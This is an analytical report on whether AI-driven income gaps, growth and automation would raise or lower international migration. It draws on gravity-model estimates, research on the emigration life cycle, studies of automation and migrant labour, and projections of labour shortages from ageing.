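In the dollar version, the income elasticity equals α times the income abroad in thousands of dollars, so it rises as the destination grows richer. In Grogger and Hanson's data, a person at the 80th percentile of income in the average destination earned about $21,900 in 2000 prices. At that income, their two larger estimates of α imply that a one percent rise in pay abroad increases migration by 1.3 to 1.6 percent. For someone at the 20th percentile, who earned about $8,200, the increase is 0.5 to 0.6 percent. With the smallest estimate of α, the increase is 0.4 percent at the 80th percentile and 0.15 percent at the 20th. Elasticities between 0.5 and 2 are therefore a reasonable range to try in the ratio version, though the true figure could be lower.

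Mayda studied yearly arrivals in 14 OECD countries between 1980 and 1996 and found that higher income in the destination country consistently increased migration. Lower income in the sending country had a weaker effect, which was sometimes not statistically significant. In the simple model, the two effects should be about equal. Mayda's explanation is that people whose incomes fall are also less able to pay for the move, which helps explain why the poorest countries do not send the most migrants. This evidence suggests that an AI boom that raised incomes in the United States would increase migration more than an equal fall in incomes in the sending countries.

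These estimates also depend on the entry rules of their time. If a country has filled its quota, a rise in its wages adds applicants but not arrivals. Mayda found that income mattered even though many of the 14 countries restricted immigration, and suggests that some quotas may not have been full and that people may have come by other routes, such as joining relatives. Under stricter limits on entry, the same rise in income would bring fewer people.

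### How earlier migrants lower the cost for later ones

In the model, most people stay at home because the costs of moving are high. These costs include the value people put on staying near family and friends, and the effect of immigration rules. Grogger and Hanson inferred them from incomes and the number of people who had moved. They expressed each cost in dollars a year relative to that of moving from Mexico to the United States, which they set at zero. The costs were often around ten times what a low-skilled worker earned at home.

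The costs vary greatly between destinations, and not only because of distance. For Turks, moving to Germany cost about $8,000 a year on this measure, compared with $40,000 for France, $53,000 for Britain and $60,000 for the United States. Germany recruited Turkish workers in the 1960s. It stopped recruiting abroad in 1973, but the workers' families kept arriving, and by 2000 Germany had about 1.27 million Turkish migrants, nearly ten times as many as France.

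People from the same country who live abroad are called a *diaspora*, and they help later migrants. A cousin in Cologne can lend the fare, offer a bed for the first few months and recommend a newcomer to an employer. Close relatives can often sponsor a visa. Each arrival makes the next move a little easier, so migration can keep growing after its original cause is gone.

Mayda found that such network effects were strong. They seem to help less-educated people most, since a graduate with a job offer has less need to stay with relatives. Grogger and Hanson found signs of this: the more people had moved between two countries by 1990, the less educated the migrants on that route were in 2000.

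A diaspora can therefore enlarge the effect of a wider income gap. Suppose that a diaspora 10 percent larger increases later migration by 4 percent. If a wider gap first raises migration by 2.6 percent, the diaspora eventually grows by 2.6 percent too, which raises migration by about another 1 percent. That enlarges the diaspora again, but each round is smaller than the last, and the total increase in migration is 2.6 ÷ (1 − 0.4), or about 4.3 percent. The 4 percent is an illustration. The real figure is hard to measure because good wages or a shared language may explain both past and current migration. Because the diaspora takes time to grow, migration in the first few years after a rise in income could understate the full effect.

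Migrants also often go where people from their country already live. The United States has large communities from Mexico, India, China and the Philippines, so a boom there would draw more people from those countries than from an equally poor country with few emigrants in America. A country with no history of immigration that grew rich from AI would start without such communities.

### From income gaps to numbers of migrants

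Suppose that people earn $50,000 a year in the destination country and $2,000 in the sending country, that wages follow output, and that the cost of moving stays the same. The table shows how the odds of moving change with incomes in each version of the model. A figure of 1.00 means no change, and 2.00 means the odds double.

| Change | New incomes abroad and at home, dollars | Ratio version, with e at 0.5 / 1 / 2 | Dollar version, with α at 0.018 / 0.060 / 0.072 |
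|---|---|---|---|
| AI's effect in the IMF's high case | 52,700 and 2,054 | 1.01 / 1.03 / 1.05 | 1.05 / 1.17 / 1.21 |
| Ten years of growth without AI | 56,300 and 2,990 | 0.87 / 0.75 / 0.57 | 1.10 / 1.38 / 1.47 |
| Destination five times richer | 250,000 and 2,000 | 2.2 / 5 / 25 | 37 / 163,000 / 1.8 million |
| Sending country five times poorer | 50,000 and 400 | 2.2 / 5 / 25 | 1.03 / 1.10 / 1.12 |

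The ratio version depends only on the change in the income ratio. In the IMF's high case, AI multiplies the ratio by 1.026, so it multiplies the odds by 1.026^e. In the dollar version, the income gap grows by 2,646 dollars, from 48,000 to 50,646. With α at 0.060, this multiplies the odds by exp(0.060 × 2.646), or 1.17.

The effect is modest in this case under both versions. If a sending country has 49 million people at home and one million in the destination, AI would eventually add about 26,000 to that million with *e* at 1, or about 170,000 with α at 0.060. Grogger and Hanson's figures describe the number of migrants living abroad, which builds up over decades, so the extra people would arrive over many years.

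Population growth could easily matter more. The model gives the odds that any one person moves, so the number who move also depends on the size of the home population. *Falling Fertility, Rising Ageing, and Global Labor Mobility* (Pritchett 2025) uses a scenario from demographers in which there is no migration and Africa gains almost 800 million people aged 15 to 64 between 2020 and 2050. Even if the odds of leaving stay the same, far more Africans will leave.

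The second row applies the World Bank's growth rates for the 2020s without AI as if they were growth in income per person. The poor country's income rises as a share of the rich country's, but the gap in dollars widens. As a result, migration falls in the ratio version and rises in the dollar version. If economists cannot agree on whether ordinary growth raises or lowers migration, they will struggle to detect AI's much smaller effect.

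In the third row, the income ratio becomes five times as large, as it might if AI came to do most work in the leading country. If 1 person in 100 had moved before, the share rises to about 5 in 100 in the ratio version with *e* at 1, and to more than 99 in 100 in the dollar version with α at 0.060.

That last figure is absurd because it applies α far outside the range of the data used to estimate it. The average gap between high earners in Grogger and Hanson's destination and sending countries was about 15,000 dollars, and this scenario adds 200,000. In the dollar version, a rise from 200,000 to 250,000 dollars counts as much as a rise from 2,000 to 52,000, though few labourers living on 2,000 dollars would value the two equally.

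The ratio version gives more believable numbers here, but it fitted the data badly. It probably also understates the effect of a boom, because it assumes that the cost of moving stays constant as a share of income abroad. A smuggler's fee of 10,000 dollars is a fifth of a year's pay at 50,000 dollars but a twenty-fifth at 250,000, so people who can borrow against future wages would find the journey much easier to pay for at the higher wage.

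In the fourth row, the ratio widens by the same amount, but because the poor country gets poorer. The ratio version predicts the same migration as before. The dollar version predicts almost no change, since a person who already earns 48,000 dollars less than an American would now earn 49,600 less. The dollar version fits better with Mayda's finding that income at home matters less than income abroad, and with the fact that people living on 400 dollars a year can rarely afford to emigrate. On this evidence, a boom in the leading country is a likelier cause of large-scale migration than poor countries falling behind, which warnings about AI and migration often emphasize.

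### Why the models forecast badly

Grogger and Hanson's equation is a type of *gravity model*, which explains the flow of people between two countries by factors such as their sizes, incomes, ties and the distance between them. In the 1850s the economist H. C. Carey argued that people attract one another as masses do in Newton's law of gravity. Geographers later turned this idea into a formula in which migration between two places is proportional to the product of their populations divided by the square of the distance between them.

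Gravity models are good at explaining why many more people have moved from Mexico to the United States than to Norway, because wages, distance, language and history all differ greatly between the two routes. But they explain little of a sudden doubling or halving of migration on one route, because distance and language do not change from year to year and income gaps change slowly.

Gaskin and Abel report that gravity models tend to predict migration poorly, even with a large set of explanatory data. They attribute this to the models predicting each year's migration only from that year's conditions. People may leave because of a crisis that began years earlier, or may need years to save the fare. In their estimates, the largest movement between two countries in a single year was about 850,000 people from Venezuela to Colombia in 2019, after years of economic collapse.

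Grogger and Hanson compared countries at a single date, 2000, which is a weakness when their estimates are used to forecast the effects of AI. To use them this way, we have to assume that a country whose income gap widens will come to send as many migrants as countries that already had a gap that large. But those countries may also differ in their schools, their history or the visas their citizens can get. A country whose gap widens because of AI will not acquire these features as a result.

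Income affects migration over time as well as between countries. Mayda's data cover the same pairs of countries for up to 17 years, and world migration fell during the recession of 2008–09. The size of the effect is less certain. The forecasts in the table would be too high if wide income gaps tend to coincide with other reasons to emigrate, and too low if networks keep enlarging the flow for decades.

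Gaskin and Abel's neural networks do have a memory that carries information from one year to the next. To test them, the researchers held back a fifth of the routes with known flows and had the networks estimate those flows from the rest. The estimates had a correlation of about 80 percent with the recorded flows, compared with 95 percent on the routes used for training. That is a good result for filling gaps in past records. Forecasting a flow in 2035 is much harder than estimating a missing flow from 2015, because the other routes' 2015 flows already reflect what happened that year.

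## Why the poorest countries do not send the most migrants

Countries as poor as Niger tend to have few emigrants, while countries about ten times richer, such as Jordan and the Philippines, tend to have many. If people moved only to earn more, the poorest countries would send the most migrants. A poor country that falls further behind because of AI may therefore send fewer migrants than the claim implies.

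### The emigration life cycle

In *The Emigration Life Cycle*, Clemens (2020) compared income per person in developing countries between 1960 and 2019 with the number of their people living abroad. He measured income at purchasing power parity (PPP), which adjusts for differences in prices so that a dollar buys about the same everywhere. On average, emigrants equalled 4 percent of the home population where income was around $1,000 a person and 11 percent where it was around $10,000. The difference was proportionally larger for emigrants living in rich countries, who equalled 0.8 percent of the home population at the lower income and 8.2 percent at the higher one.

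The share falls above about $10,000, and by $40,000 it is again close to that of the poorest countries. *From Root Causes to Shared Gains* (Clemens, 2025), a review of later research, puts the turning point between $10,000 and $15,000. This rise and fall is called the *emigration life cycle* or the migration hump.

Comparing Niger with Jordan does not show what would happen if Niger became as rich as Jordan, so Clemens also followed each country over time. Below $10,000, a one percent rise in a country's income went with, on average, a 0.35 percent rise in its emigrant share and a 0.74 percent rise in the share living in rich countries. But among four countries that grew between 1970 and 2019 and stayed poor, the emigrant share fell in Burkina Faso and Mozambique and rose in Uganda and Haiti.

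The same pattern appears among Europeans who moved to the United States, Canada and Argentina before 1914, but emigration began to fall at a much lower income, around $3,000 a person. The richest countries then had only $5,000 to $8,000 a person, so people had less to gain by leaving once their own country reached $3,000. If AI makes rich countries much richer, the turning point may move up again. Middle-income countries where emigration was about to fall could then send many migrants for longer. This is an extrapolation from two periods that differed in many other ways.

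### What changes as a country grows richer

The simplest explanation for the rising part of the curve is that people need money to leave. *Migration from Developing Countries* (Clemens and Mendola, 2020) used Gallup interviews with 653,613 people in 99 developing countries between 2010 and 2015, of whom 7,013 were actively preparing to emigrate. In low-income countries, those preparing to emigrate had incomes 30 percent higher than everyone else's, and those preparing to go to a rich country had incomes 73 percent higher. In 93 of the 99 countries, people preparing to emigrate were better off than average.

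Schooling and other traits recorded in the survey account for about half of the 30 percent. Education raises a person's pay abroad as well as at home, as Clemens and Mendola show with an example. An unskilled worker earns $7,000 at home and $20,000 abroad, and moving costs $12,000. Each year of schooling adds about 10 percent to pay at home and 6 percent abroad. After paying for the move, a worker with six years of schooling gains $3,912 and one with twelve years gains $5,848. The second worker is richer at home and still has more reason to go, because 6 percent of a high wage is more money than 10 percent of a low one. (This assumes that people respond to gains in dollars, as in one version of the choice model.)

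Growth also brings trade, travel and contacts abroad, and each person who leaves makes the move easier for friends and relatives. Growth can also raise people's hopes faster than their incomes. A family may feel poorer when its neighbours buy a car, even if its own income has not changed. But Gallup's surveys found that the wish to leave is already common in very poor countries. The main obstacle there is that few people have the means to act on it.

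The age of a country's population also affects how many people leave. As a country develops, fewer children die, but birth rates take longer to fall, so many more children survive. About twenty years later, they start looking for work at the same time and have to compete harder for jobs at home. They are also at an age when moving is easier than it is for older people.

Clemens estimated how much of the rise in emigration since 1960 came from three of these changes: more schooling, more young adults and the shift from farms to cities. Together they could account for the whole rise. The number of young adults seemed to matter most, but the estimates were too imprecise to rank the three with confidence. Once he held them constant, higher income was no longer associated with more emigration, and may have been associated with slightly less.

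He found little support for two other explanations, transport costs and visa rules. Transport costs fell much further in the nineteenth century than after 1960, yet the curve looks similar in both periods. Visa rules cannot be the main reason that poor countries send few migrants, because the three destinations placed no substantial limits on Europeans before 1914 and the poorest European countries still sent few.

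These causes work at very different speeds. AI could change incomes in a poor country within a few years, but the number of young adults changes slowly, since everyone who will be 25 in 2040 has already been born.

### Whether growth itself raises emigration

Benček and Schneiderheinze (2019), in *Higher economic growth in poor countries, lower migration flows to the OECD*, argue that the life cycle is largely an illusion created by comparing different kinds of country. They divided countries outside the OECD by their average income between 1960 and 2010. Of those below $5,000 a person, 31 percent were landlocked, compared with 10 percent of the richer ones. The poorer countries were also farther from the OECD and less likely to have been colonies of its members. Such features can keep a country poor and its people at home, and economic growth does not change them.

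They then followed 54 countries whose income per person stayed below $7,000, using yearly migration to 16 OECD countries from 1980 to 2014. Across countries, 1 percent more GDP was associated with about 0.8 percent more emigrants. Within each country over time, it was associated with about 0.5 percent fewer. This decrease was largest in the countries that grew fastest, and small and not statistically significant in those that barely grew. This suggests that the pattern came more from growth keeping people at home than from recessions driving them out.

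Berthiaume, Leefmans and colleagues (2021) reached a similar conclusion in a World Bank paper, *A Reappraisal of the Migration-Development Nexus*, using data on migration between 180 countries over fifty years. They found the hump in the data as a whole, but in 44 countries that had risen from low to middle income, emigration fell as income grew. They do not claim to have shown cause and effect, partly because they could not fully account for changes in the appeal of other destinations.

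Clemens replies that Benček and Schneiderheinze measured the effect of good and bad years, not of development. Their model controls for population, which tends to grow steadily, as does GDP. The control therefore absorbs the steady part of economic growth and leaves mostly short-run ups and downs. In their data, a country with a GDP of $500 a person sends 0.3 percent of its population abroad per decade. He also calculates that if emigration fell by half a percent for every one percent of growth, as they estimate, the rate would be 0.08 percent by the time the country reached $7,000 a person. In the same data, countries at that level send about 3 percent.

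This calculation is a good reason not to apply the estimate over generations. The statistical criticism is weaker. Some economies grow much faster than their populations and others barely keep up, so a single control for population cannot remove the long-run growth of all 54 countries. Benček and Schneiderheinze also got a negative result when they used income and emigration per person, and when they averaged the data over five- or seven-year periods.

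Since then the two sides have moved closer. In a later version under the same title, Benček and Schneiderheinze (2024) limit their claim to periods of up to ten years and accept that education, population change and the move out of farming could still raise emigration in the long term. Schneiderheinze also told The Correspondent that the finding "is still a correlation" (*A key assumption about migration turns out to be wrong*).

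Both sides could be right, because growth can make every group in a country less likely to emigrate and still raise the overall emigration rate. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. As an invented example, suppose that 2 percent of people with primary schooling emigrate and 6 percent of those with secondary schooling. Wages at home then rise, and the rates fall to 1.8 and 5.4 percent. Over the same generation, the share of people with secondary schooling grows from 20 to 50 percent. The overall rate rises from 2.8 to 3.6 percent because more people now belong to the group that emigrates more. Clemens and Mendola argue that development works this way.

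Yearly data over a decade mostly capture the first effect, the fall in emigration within each group, because schooling and the age of the population change little in that time. Data covering half a century include both effects but do not distinguish what growth causes from what merely accompanies it. Because Clemens and Mendola's interviews record only who is preparing to leave a country at a given time, they cannot show what would happen if everyone's income rose.

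The World Bank paper is harder to reconcile with the other findings because its data also cover fifty years. The difference may arise because Berthiaume and colleagues removed the effects of anything that raised or lowered migration from all countries to a given destination in the same decade, including growth that the sending countries shared. However, when Clemens removed changes common to all developing countries, he still found that emigration rose by 0.15 percent for each 1 percent rise in income. The disagreement about the long run is not settled.

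### Aid and cash transfers

Many governments give aid partly in the hope that people will stay where they are. Clemens concludes from the research that aid does not systematically reduce emigration and may increase it. Clemens thinks aid generally increases growth modestly, which gives some people the money to leave, and builds contacts between donor and recipient countries. Some narrower programmes do keep people at home. For example, aid that pays for health care jobs can deter doctors and nurses from emigrating.

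Benček and Schneiderheinze expect growth to reduce emigration, but they too doubt that aid can reduce it much, because the effect they found is fairly small and aid has had little success in raising growth for long.

Cash transfers to households are a cleaner test of how money affects migration, because at first they change little else. Clemens and Mendola cite studies in Mexico, Honduras and the Comoros in which transfers increased migration abroad. In China and Indonesia, transfers increased migration from villages to cities. These results fit the idea that poor people stay partly because they cannot pay to leave.

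The grant results do not contradict the finding that short-run growth reduces emigration. A grant helps a family pay the fare but does not improve local wages. Growth can do both, and better wages give people a reason to stay. Which effect is stronger seems to depend on how poor people are to begin with. Benček and Schneiderheinze cite work by Samuel Bazzi on Indonesia, where a rise in income increased emigration from poor rural areas and reduced it from the most developed ones.

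Payments that stop when a person emigrates can reduce emigration while they last. An Indian programme that offered paid work in villages reduced migration within the country, because people had to be in the village to get the work.

### Three ways AI could leave a country behind

AI could leave a sending country behind in at least three ways. Its economy could stop growing while others grow quickly, it could grow but more slowly than the others, or it could suddenly lose income it already has.

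Suppose income per person in a poor country would have grown 3 percent a year for ten years without AI. The table shows how slower growth would change migration to rich countries under the two main estimates, 0.74 from Clemens and −0.5 from Benček and Schneiderheinze.

| Growth at home over ten years | Change in emigration, Clemens's estimate | Change in emigration, Benček and Schneiderheinze's estimate |
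|---|---|---|
| None, instead of 3 percent a year | 20 percent lower | 16 percent higher |
| 2 percent a year, instead of 3 | 7 percent lower | 5 percent higher |

Clemens's estimate is for the share of people living abroad and the other is for yearly departures, so the columns are only roughly comparable. Both calculations also use a correlation as if it were causal. Neither suggests a mass exodus, since even on the estimate more favourable to the claim, a lost decade would raise yearly emigration from a poor country by about a sixth.

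A country that stops growing at $2,000 a person stays on the low part of the emigration curve. Fewer families can save the fare than if the economy had grown, and fewer people may finish school or meet anyone who has gone abroad. The table leaves out the boom in the destination country, which encourages emigration. In the IMF's high case that boom is small, and the loss of growth at home could easily outweigh it. If incomes in the leading country rose fivefold, the draw for migrants would probably be stronger. Emigration from a stagnant country could rise from today's level because it has more young adults and still be lower than it would have been with growth.

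Recent history does not suggest that falling behind is the main cause of migration. Poor countries fell behind in the second half of the twentieth century, but since 1995 they have grown faster than rich ones on average. Yet yearly migration has more than doubled as a share of world population since 2000. Clemens thinks this catching up explains a substantial part of today's migration pressure.

The claim is more plausible for middle-income countries. In a country with an average income of $12,000, many people can already afford to leave. If AI halts growth there, incomes do not rise enough for more of them to choose to stay, and emigration stays near its peak instead of declining.

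Slower growth is the scenario closest to what the IMF expects, since its model has AI raising output everywhere, but by less in poor countries. Clemens's estimate implies that the 2.7 percent gain in low-income countries would increase emigration to rich countries by about 2 percent, while Benček and Schneiderheinze's implies that the same gain would reduce emigration by a little over 1 percent. In either case, the wider income gap would separately increase emigration by a few percent.

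If AI instead slowed a poor country's growth, it would mainly lengthen the emigration life cycle. With growth of 3 percent a year, a country with an income of $2,000 a person takes 54 years to reach $10,000, and with 2 percent it takes 81. Emigration would rise more slowly, but it would also start to decline a generation later.

People who suddenly lose a good income have a new reason to leave and can still afford to, because they keep their schooling, their contacts and, for a while, their savings. People who were always poor have long had a reason to leave but lacked the means. When Ecuador's economy collapsed, the people who stood to lose most were the most likely to leave for the United States or Spain, according to research that Clemens and Mendola cite. The mass movement from Venezuela to Colombia in the late 2010s also followed the collapse of a once fairly prosperous economy.

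If AI took over the work of a country's call centres, it would affect people of this kind, many of them young, educated and able to speak a foreign language. Emigration might change differently in a farming region whose exports suddenly lost value. In the poor parts of Indonesia that Bazzi studied, higher incomes increased emigration, so a loss of income there would probably reduce it.

Benček and Schneiderheinze found no significant change in emigration from the poor countries they studied in years of unusually low growth. In wartime, emigration was about two-thirds higher than in peacetime. An economic shock may have to be deep, or come with political breakdown, before large numbers of people leave a poor country. How quickly they leave may also matter, because a family that waits several years for the economy to recover may have spent the money it needed to go.

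## What AI does to the demand for migrant workers

People who want to move for better pay need an employer in the destination country, and AI could reduce the number of jobs open to them. Earlier waves of automation mostly moved migrants into different kinds of work, and there is little evidence that they reduced immigration. That pattern may continue as long as AI is better at office work than at physical work, because many migrants do jobs that robots still do badly.

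### How automation can lower or raise demand

When a machine takes over part of a job, employers need fewer hours of work for the same output. Economists call this the *displacement effect*. The product also becomes cheaper, so customers buy more of it and have money left for other things. Both changes raise demand for tasks that machines cannot do, which is the *expansion effect*. *The Impact of Technology on Migration to the United States* (Viollaz, Laguinge and Moroz, 2025), a World Bank paper on migrants from Central America and the Dominican Republic, discusses both effects and adds that technology can create new kinds of work.

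Suppose building a house takes 1,000 hours of labour, wages make up 40 percent of the price, and factory-made walls save 20 percent of the hours at no extra cost. The price falls by 8 percent. If buyers then order 9 percent more houses, builders work 872 hours (800 × 1.09) for every 1,000 they worked before. Buyers would have to order 25 percent more houses to keep all the builders in work, and an 8 percent price cut probably wouldn't raise orders that much.

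Within a single occupation, then, AI often eliminates more work than it creates, and most of the new work is in other occupations. Families who saved money on a house may spend it in restaurants, and the engineers who designed the walls may hire a cleaner. Migrants gain if they work where that money is spent, or can move there. They gain less if most of the profit goes to a few owners who save it.

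### Which migrant jobs machines can do

Economists who study automation usually divide work into tasks. A task is *routine* if someone could write down every step in advance, as with packing boxes or entering data. Non-routine tasks include manual work such as gardening, where every garden is different, and work that depends on dealing with people, such as counselling. Computers and older industrial robots took over routine tasks. Language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can also do much non-routine office work without anyone writing down the steps.

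Viollaz and her co-authors applied two measures of automation risk to recent migrants from Central America and the Dominican Republic and got opposite results. The first, published by Frey and Osborne in 2017, estimates the probability that computers or robots could take over each occupation. It puts the risk for these migrants at about 70 percent, the highest of any group in the comparison. The second, from Eloundou and others in 2023, estimates the share of a worker's tasks that language models could affect. That share is 16 percent for the median migrant from the region, compared with 44 percent for American workers.

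The measures differ because Frey and Osborne's includes robots. A roofer's job is threatened much more by a machine that can climb a ladder than by a program that writes reports. Neither measure gives a date for automation, and both predate the AI agents and robots of late 2026. The table applies the same reasoning to six common migrant jobs, ordered roughly by how much of the work machines can now do.

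| Work | What machines already do | What they do badly or rarely |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Write, test and correct code, often on long tasks with little help | Decide what a customer needs |
| Driving | Carry passengers without a driver in some cities | Cope with unmapped roads and heavy snow, carry goods to the door |
| Farming | Sow and harvest grain, milk cows | Pick soft fruit that bruises easily and ripens unevenly |
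| Cleaning | Scrub large, open floors | Clean hotel rooms, kitchens and bathrooms |
| Construction | Make standard parts in factories | Wire, plumb and repair buildings on site |
| Care | Keep records, raise the alarm after a fall | Lift, wash and dress frail people safely |

Frey and Osborne named perception and handling objects as the main obstacles for robots. AI is reducing both obstacles, but the gains come first in factories and warehouses, where floors are flat and objects are similar. A robot that can make a bed in a demonstration will replace cleaners only if it can make thousands without breaking anything and costs less than employing them.

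Software is the exception among these jobs because AI can do it without a physical body. Migrants from outside Central America and the Dominican Republic are more likely to work in computing, management and education, according to Viollaz and colleagues, so today's AI threatens their work more directly. Governments that select immigrants for their degrees may be selecting the people whose work AI can do most easily.

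### What farms did when the migrants left

Farms buy a machine only when it costs less than the workers it would replace. Suppose a picking machine costs $60,000 a year to own and run, and does the work of two people. It saves money only if each picker costs more than $30,000 a year. A farm that can hire migrants for $25,000 each will hire them, but if the government sends the migrants home and the wage rises to $35,000, the farm will buy the machine.

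The United States once ran something close to a test of this. From 1942 to 1964, the Bracero programme brought Mexican men to American farms on seasonal contracts. The government then ended it, shutting out almost half a million workers, in the hope of raising pay and employment for American farm workers. *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy* (Clemens, Lewis and Postel, 2018) uses state records to test whether this worked, comparing states that had relied heavily on braceros with states that had hardly used them. If losing the braceros helped American farm workers, their wages and employment should have improved most in the states that had relied on braceros heavily.

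Clemens and colleagues found no sign of this. They calculated how much wages should have risen if farms had kept the same methods and crops, and the data ruled out a rise that large. The results were consistent with no effect on wages or employment. Farms had changed what they grew and adopted methods that needed less labour. In the best-known case, tomatoes for canning, a mechanical harvester already existed, and within a few years of the programme's end it was picking most of the Californian crop.

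Pritchett instead takes the same result as evidence that braceros and American workers were not competing for the same jobs, so removing the braceros did little for the Americans. Both explanations can be true, since a farmer who cannot find Americans to pick tomatoes has more reason to buy a harvester. Viollaz and her co-authors also cite later studies in which stricter immigration enforcement led farms to automate.

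In these cases, a suitable machine was already on sale or nearly ready. Where there is no such machine, a farm can switch to another crop, or the country can import the food. A care home has no similar alternative, so if it loses its migrant staff before robots can do their work, it must raise wages, close beds or leave residents with less help.

### What happened when computers and robots spread

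In research on the United States that Viollaz and colleagues review, Basso, Peri and Rahman found that computers attracted immigrants rather than reducing the need for them. Computers replaced routine clerical and factory work, but they raised the demand for analysis at one end of the job market and for manual services at the other. Many immigrants specialised in manual services.

This change was extreme among workers from Central America and the Dominican Republic. In 1970, nearly half of those who had recently arrived in the United States worked in production jobs, such as factory assembly. By 2021, only 8 percent of recent arrivals did, and construction had become their largest occupation. The men moved mainly into manual work that is hard to automate, and the women into jobs dealing with people, such as serving. American-born workers and migrants from richer countries moved up into management,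 computing and other professional jobs.

Migration from the region grew over these fifty years, even though the factory jobs that once employed half the newcomers nearly disappeared. That growth is weak evidence that automation raised demand, because civil wars and dictatorships also drove people out in the 1980s and 1990s. But it does show that far more migrants could find work in the United States while employers automated the jobs migrants used to do. The new work paid poorly, and recent migrants' real hourly wages grew by only 0.2 percent a year between 2000 and 2021.

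For industrial robots, Viollaz and her co-authors compared 741 local labour markets across the United States between 2000 and 2019. Nobody counts the robots in every town, so they estimated each area's exposure from its mix of industries:

exposure = sum over industries of (industry's share of local jobs × new robots per thousand workers in that industry nationally)

If a tenth of a town's jobs are in car making, its exposure score includes a tenth of that industry's figure, and its other industries are weighted the same way. The study then compares how the number of migrants from the region changed in more and less exposed areas.

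Robots had no clear overall effect on the number of migrants in an area from 2010 to 2019. One more robot per thousand workers was associated with 92 fewer migrants, but the margin of error runs from about 290 fewer to 100 more, which is too wide to rule out a real loss of jobs. The result was clearest for migrants who had at least started college. For each additional robot per thousand workers, their number fell by about 60 and the share of them in work fell by about 0.4 percentage points. Between 2000 and 2010, when firms installed fewer robots, that share had risen by 0.25 points instead.

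Nearly half of the college-educated migrants were in jobs that need little education, such as cooking and cleaning, compared with about 20 percent of similarly educated Americans. This may help explain why factory robots would affect them. Viollaz and colleagues suggest that robots at first created more of these jobs by making the economy richer, and that this effect weakened after 2010. They call this speculation and do not claim that robots caused the changes. Areas short of migrants may buy more robots, as the farms did after 1964, which would produce the same pattern.

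*Robots, AI and Immigration* (Giesing and Rude, 2022) found that robots in Germany lowered migrants' wages at every skill level but had no significant effect on native workers' wages. The study used a method designed to separate the effect of robots from other local changes. Migrants also seem less likely to change industry when technology changes, perhaps because they have more trouble getting training. Lower wages make moving less worthwhile, so automation could discourage migration even where employers keep hiring.

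In its five-year plan, Malaysia's government aims to reduce the number of low-skilled foreign workers and presents automation as a way to manage without them. The World Bank's *Migration, Automation, and the Malaysian Labor Market* (2024) notes that low-skilled migration has sometimes slowed automation in other countries, but that nobody has tested whether it does so in Malaysia.

Migrants in Malaysia do look easier to replace, because they are more likely to do tasks that machines could take over, even compared with Malaysians who have similar qualifications. But Malaysians make up a much larger share of the workforce, so the World Bank expects automation to affect many of them too. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's summary of the research, *Malaysia World Bank assessment finds automation on the horizon*, automation will change the kind of workers Malaysia needs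 without ending its demand for migrants.

### Karp's forecast

Alex Karp, chief executive of the American software company Palantir, expects AI to break with this history. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, he said that AI would displace so many workers that rich countries would no longer need mass immigration. Bloomberg's *Palantir CEO Says AI to Make Large-Scale Immigration Obsolete* (2026) quotes him as saying there will be "more than enough jobs for the citizens of your nation", especially for those with vocational training. He made an exception for immigrants with very specialised skills.

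On this argument, AI could reduce demand for migrant workers even without robots that can lay bricks or wash patients, if it takes over enough office work that citizens move into the manual jobs migrants do now. An insurance clerk who loses her job might retrain as an electrician or a care worker.

The Bracero case is a reason for doubt, since American farm employment did not rise when the Mexican workers left. But Americans in the 1960s had plenty of other jobs. If AI removed many of the alternatives, more citizens might accept work they now refuse. The fall in employment among college-educated Central Americans after 2010 may be an early case of this, since Viollaz and her co-authors offer stiffer competition for low-skilled jobs as one explanation.

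Retraining also takes time, and the vacancies may be far from the people who lost their jobs. A 55-year-old accountant may retire early rather than work on a building site. Employers could attract more citizens by paying more, but higher wages would also make machines worth buying and the jobs more attractive to people abroad.

### Pritchett's forecast

Pritchett expects rich countries to need far more foreign workers because their populations are ageing. His *Global Labor Mobility between Shrinking and Growing Labor Forces* (2026) estimates that letting people move to where workers are scarce could produce gains worth trillions of dollars.

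In an earlier draft, Pritchett calculates what would happen to 32 rich democracies if nobody moved between countries. Between 2020 and 2050 the number of people aged 15 to 64 would fall by 18 percent, from 667 million to 547 million. The number aged 65 and over would rise by 54 percent, from 204 million to 315 million. He then works out how many more workers each country would need to keep its 2020 ratio of workers to older people:

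extra workers = 2020 ratio × older people in 2050 − workers in 2050

| Country | Change in workers, 2020–2050, millions | Workers per person aged 65 or over, 2020 | The same in 2050 | Extra workers needed, millions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | −8.0 | 3.10 | 1.86 | 107 |
| Germany | −10.0 | 2.37 | 1.41 | 23 |
| Italy | −7.7 | 1.80 | 0.91 | 17 |
| Spain | −6.8 | 2.45 | 0.99 | 24 |
| Japan | −18.7 | 1.83 | 1.24 | 23 |
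| South Korea | −7.5 | 3.46 | 1.16 | 41 |
| All 32 countries | −82.2 | 2.55 | 1.49 | 351 |

Later retirement would reduce Europe's shortfall but not eliminate it. If every European country matched the rich world's highest employment rate at each age, the shortfall would halve from about 150 million to 75 million. In Germany, 72 percent of people aged 65 to 69 would then be working or looking for work, compared with 21 percent now.

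Pritchett doubts that voters in the rich democracies would accept enough permanent immigrants to fill the shortage of workers. Even if migrants from elsewhere, together with their families, reached a quarter of the population, these countries would still be 270 million workers short. He proposes admitting the rest on temporary work visas.

The 351 million figure measures ageing, not future job vacancies. It is based on each country needing as many workers per older person in 2050 as in 2020, however much each worker produces. A vacancy exists only if someone can pay the wages. In elderly care, that is often the government, and a shrinking workforce will also reduce its tax revenue.

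### Ageing against automation

Higher productivity could make up for a smaller workforce, and the growth needed is not very high. By Pritchett's figures, output per worker in the 32 countries would have to rise by about 21 percent over thirty years, or 0.6 percent a year, to keep output per person aged 15 or over from falling. Producing as much for each older person in 2050 as in 2020 would require output per worker to rise by 71 percent, or 1.8 percent a year.

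AI could supply much of the growth needed to offset ageing. In the World Bank's most optimistic scenario for the 2020s, AI adds 2.4 percentage points a year to potential growth in advanced economies. If that lasted, rich countries would have no general reason to bring in workers to make up for ageing. In the high case of the IMF's model, AI raises American productivity by 4.3 percent over ten years, or about 0.4 percent a year, which would offset only part of the effect of ageing.

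These averages count all output alike, but an hour saved in an accounts department does not provide care for an older person. If each older person needs as much care as today, care work in the 32 countries will grow by 54 percent. To provide it without using a larger share of the shrinking workforce, care homes and families would have to cut the hours spent on each older person by 47 percent. Software that writes up patients' notes can save some of that time, but most of it is spent on physical help, which robots do worse than any other work in the earlier table.

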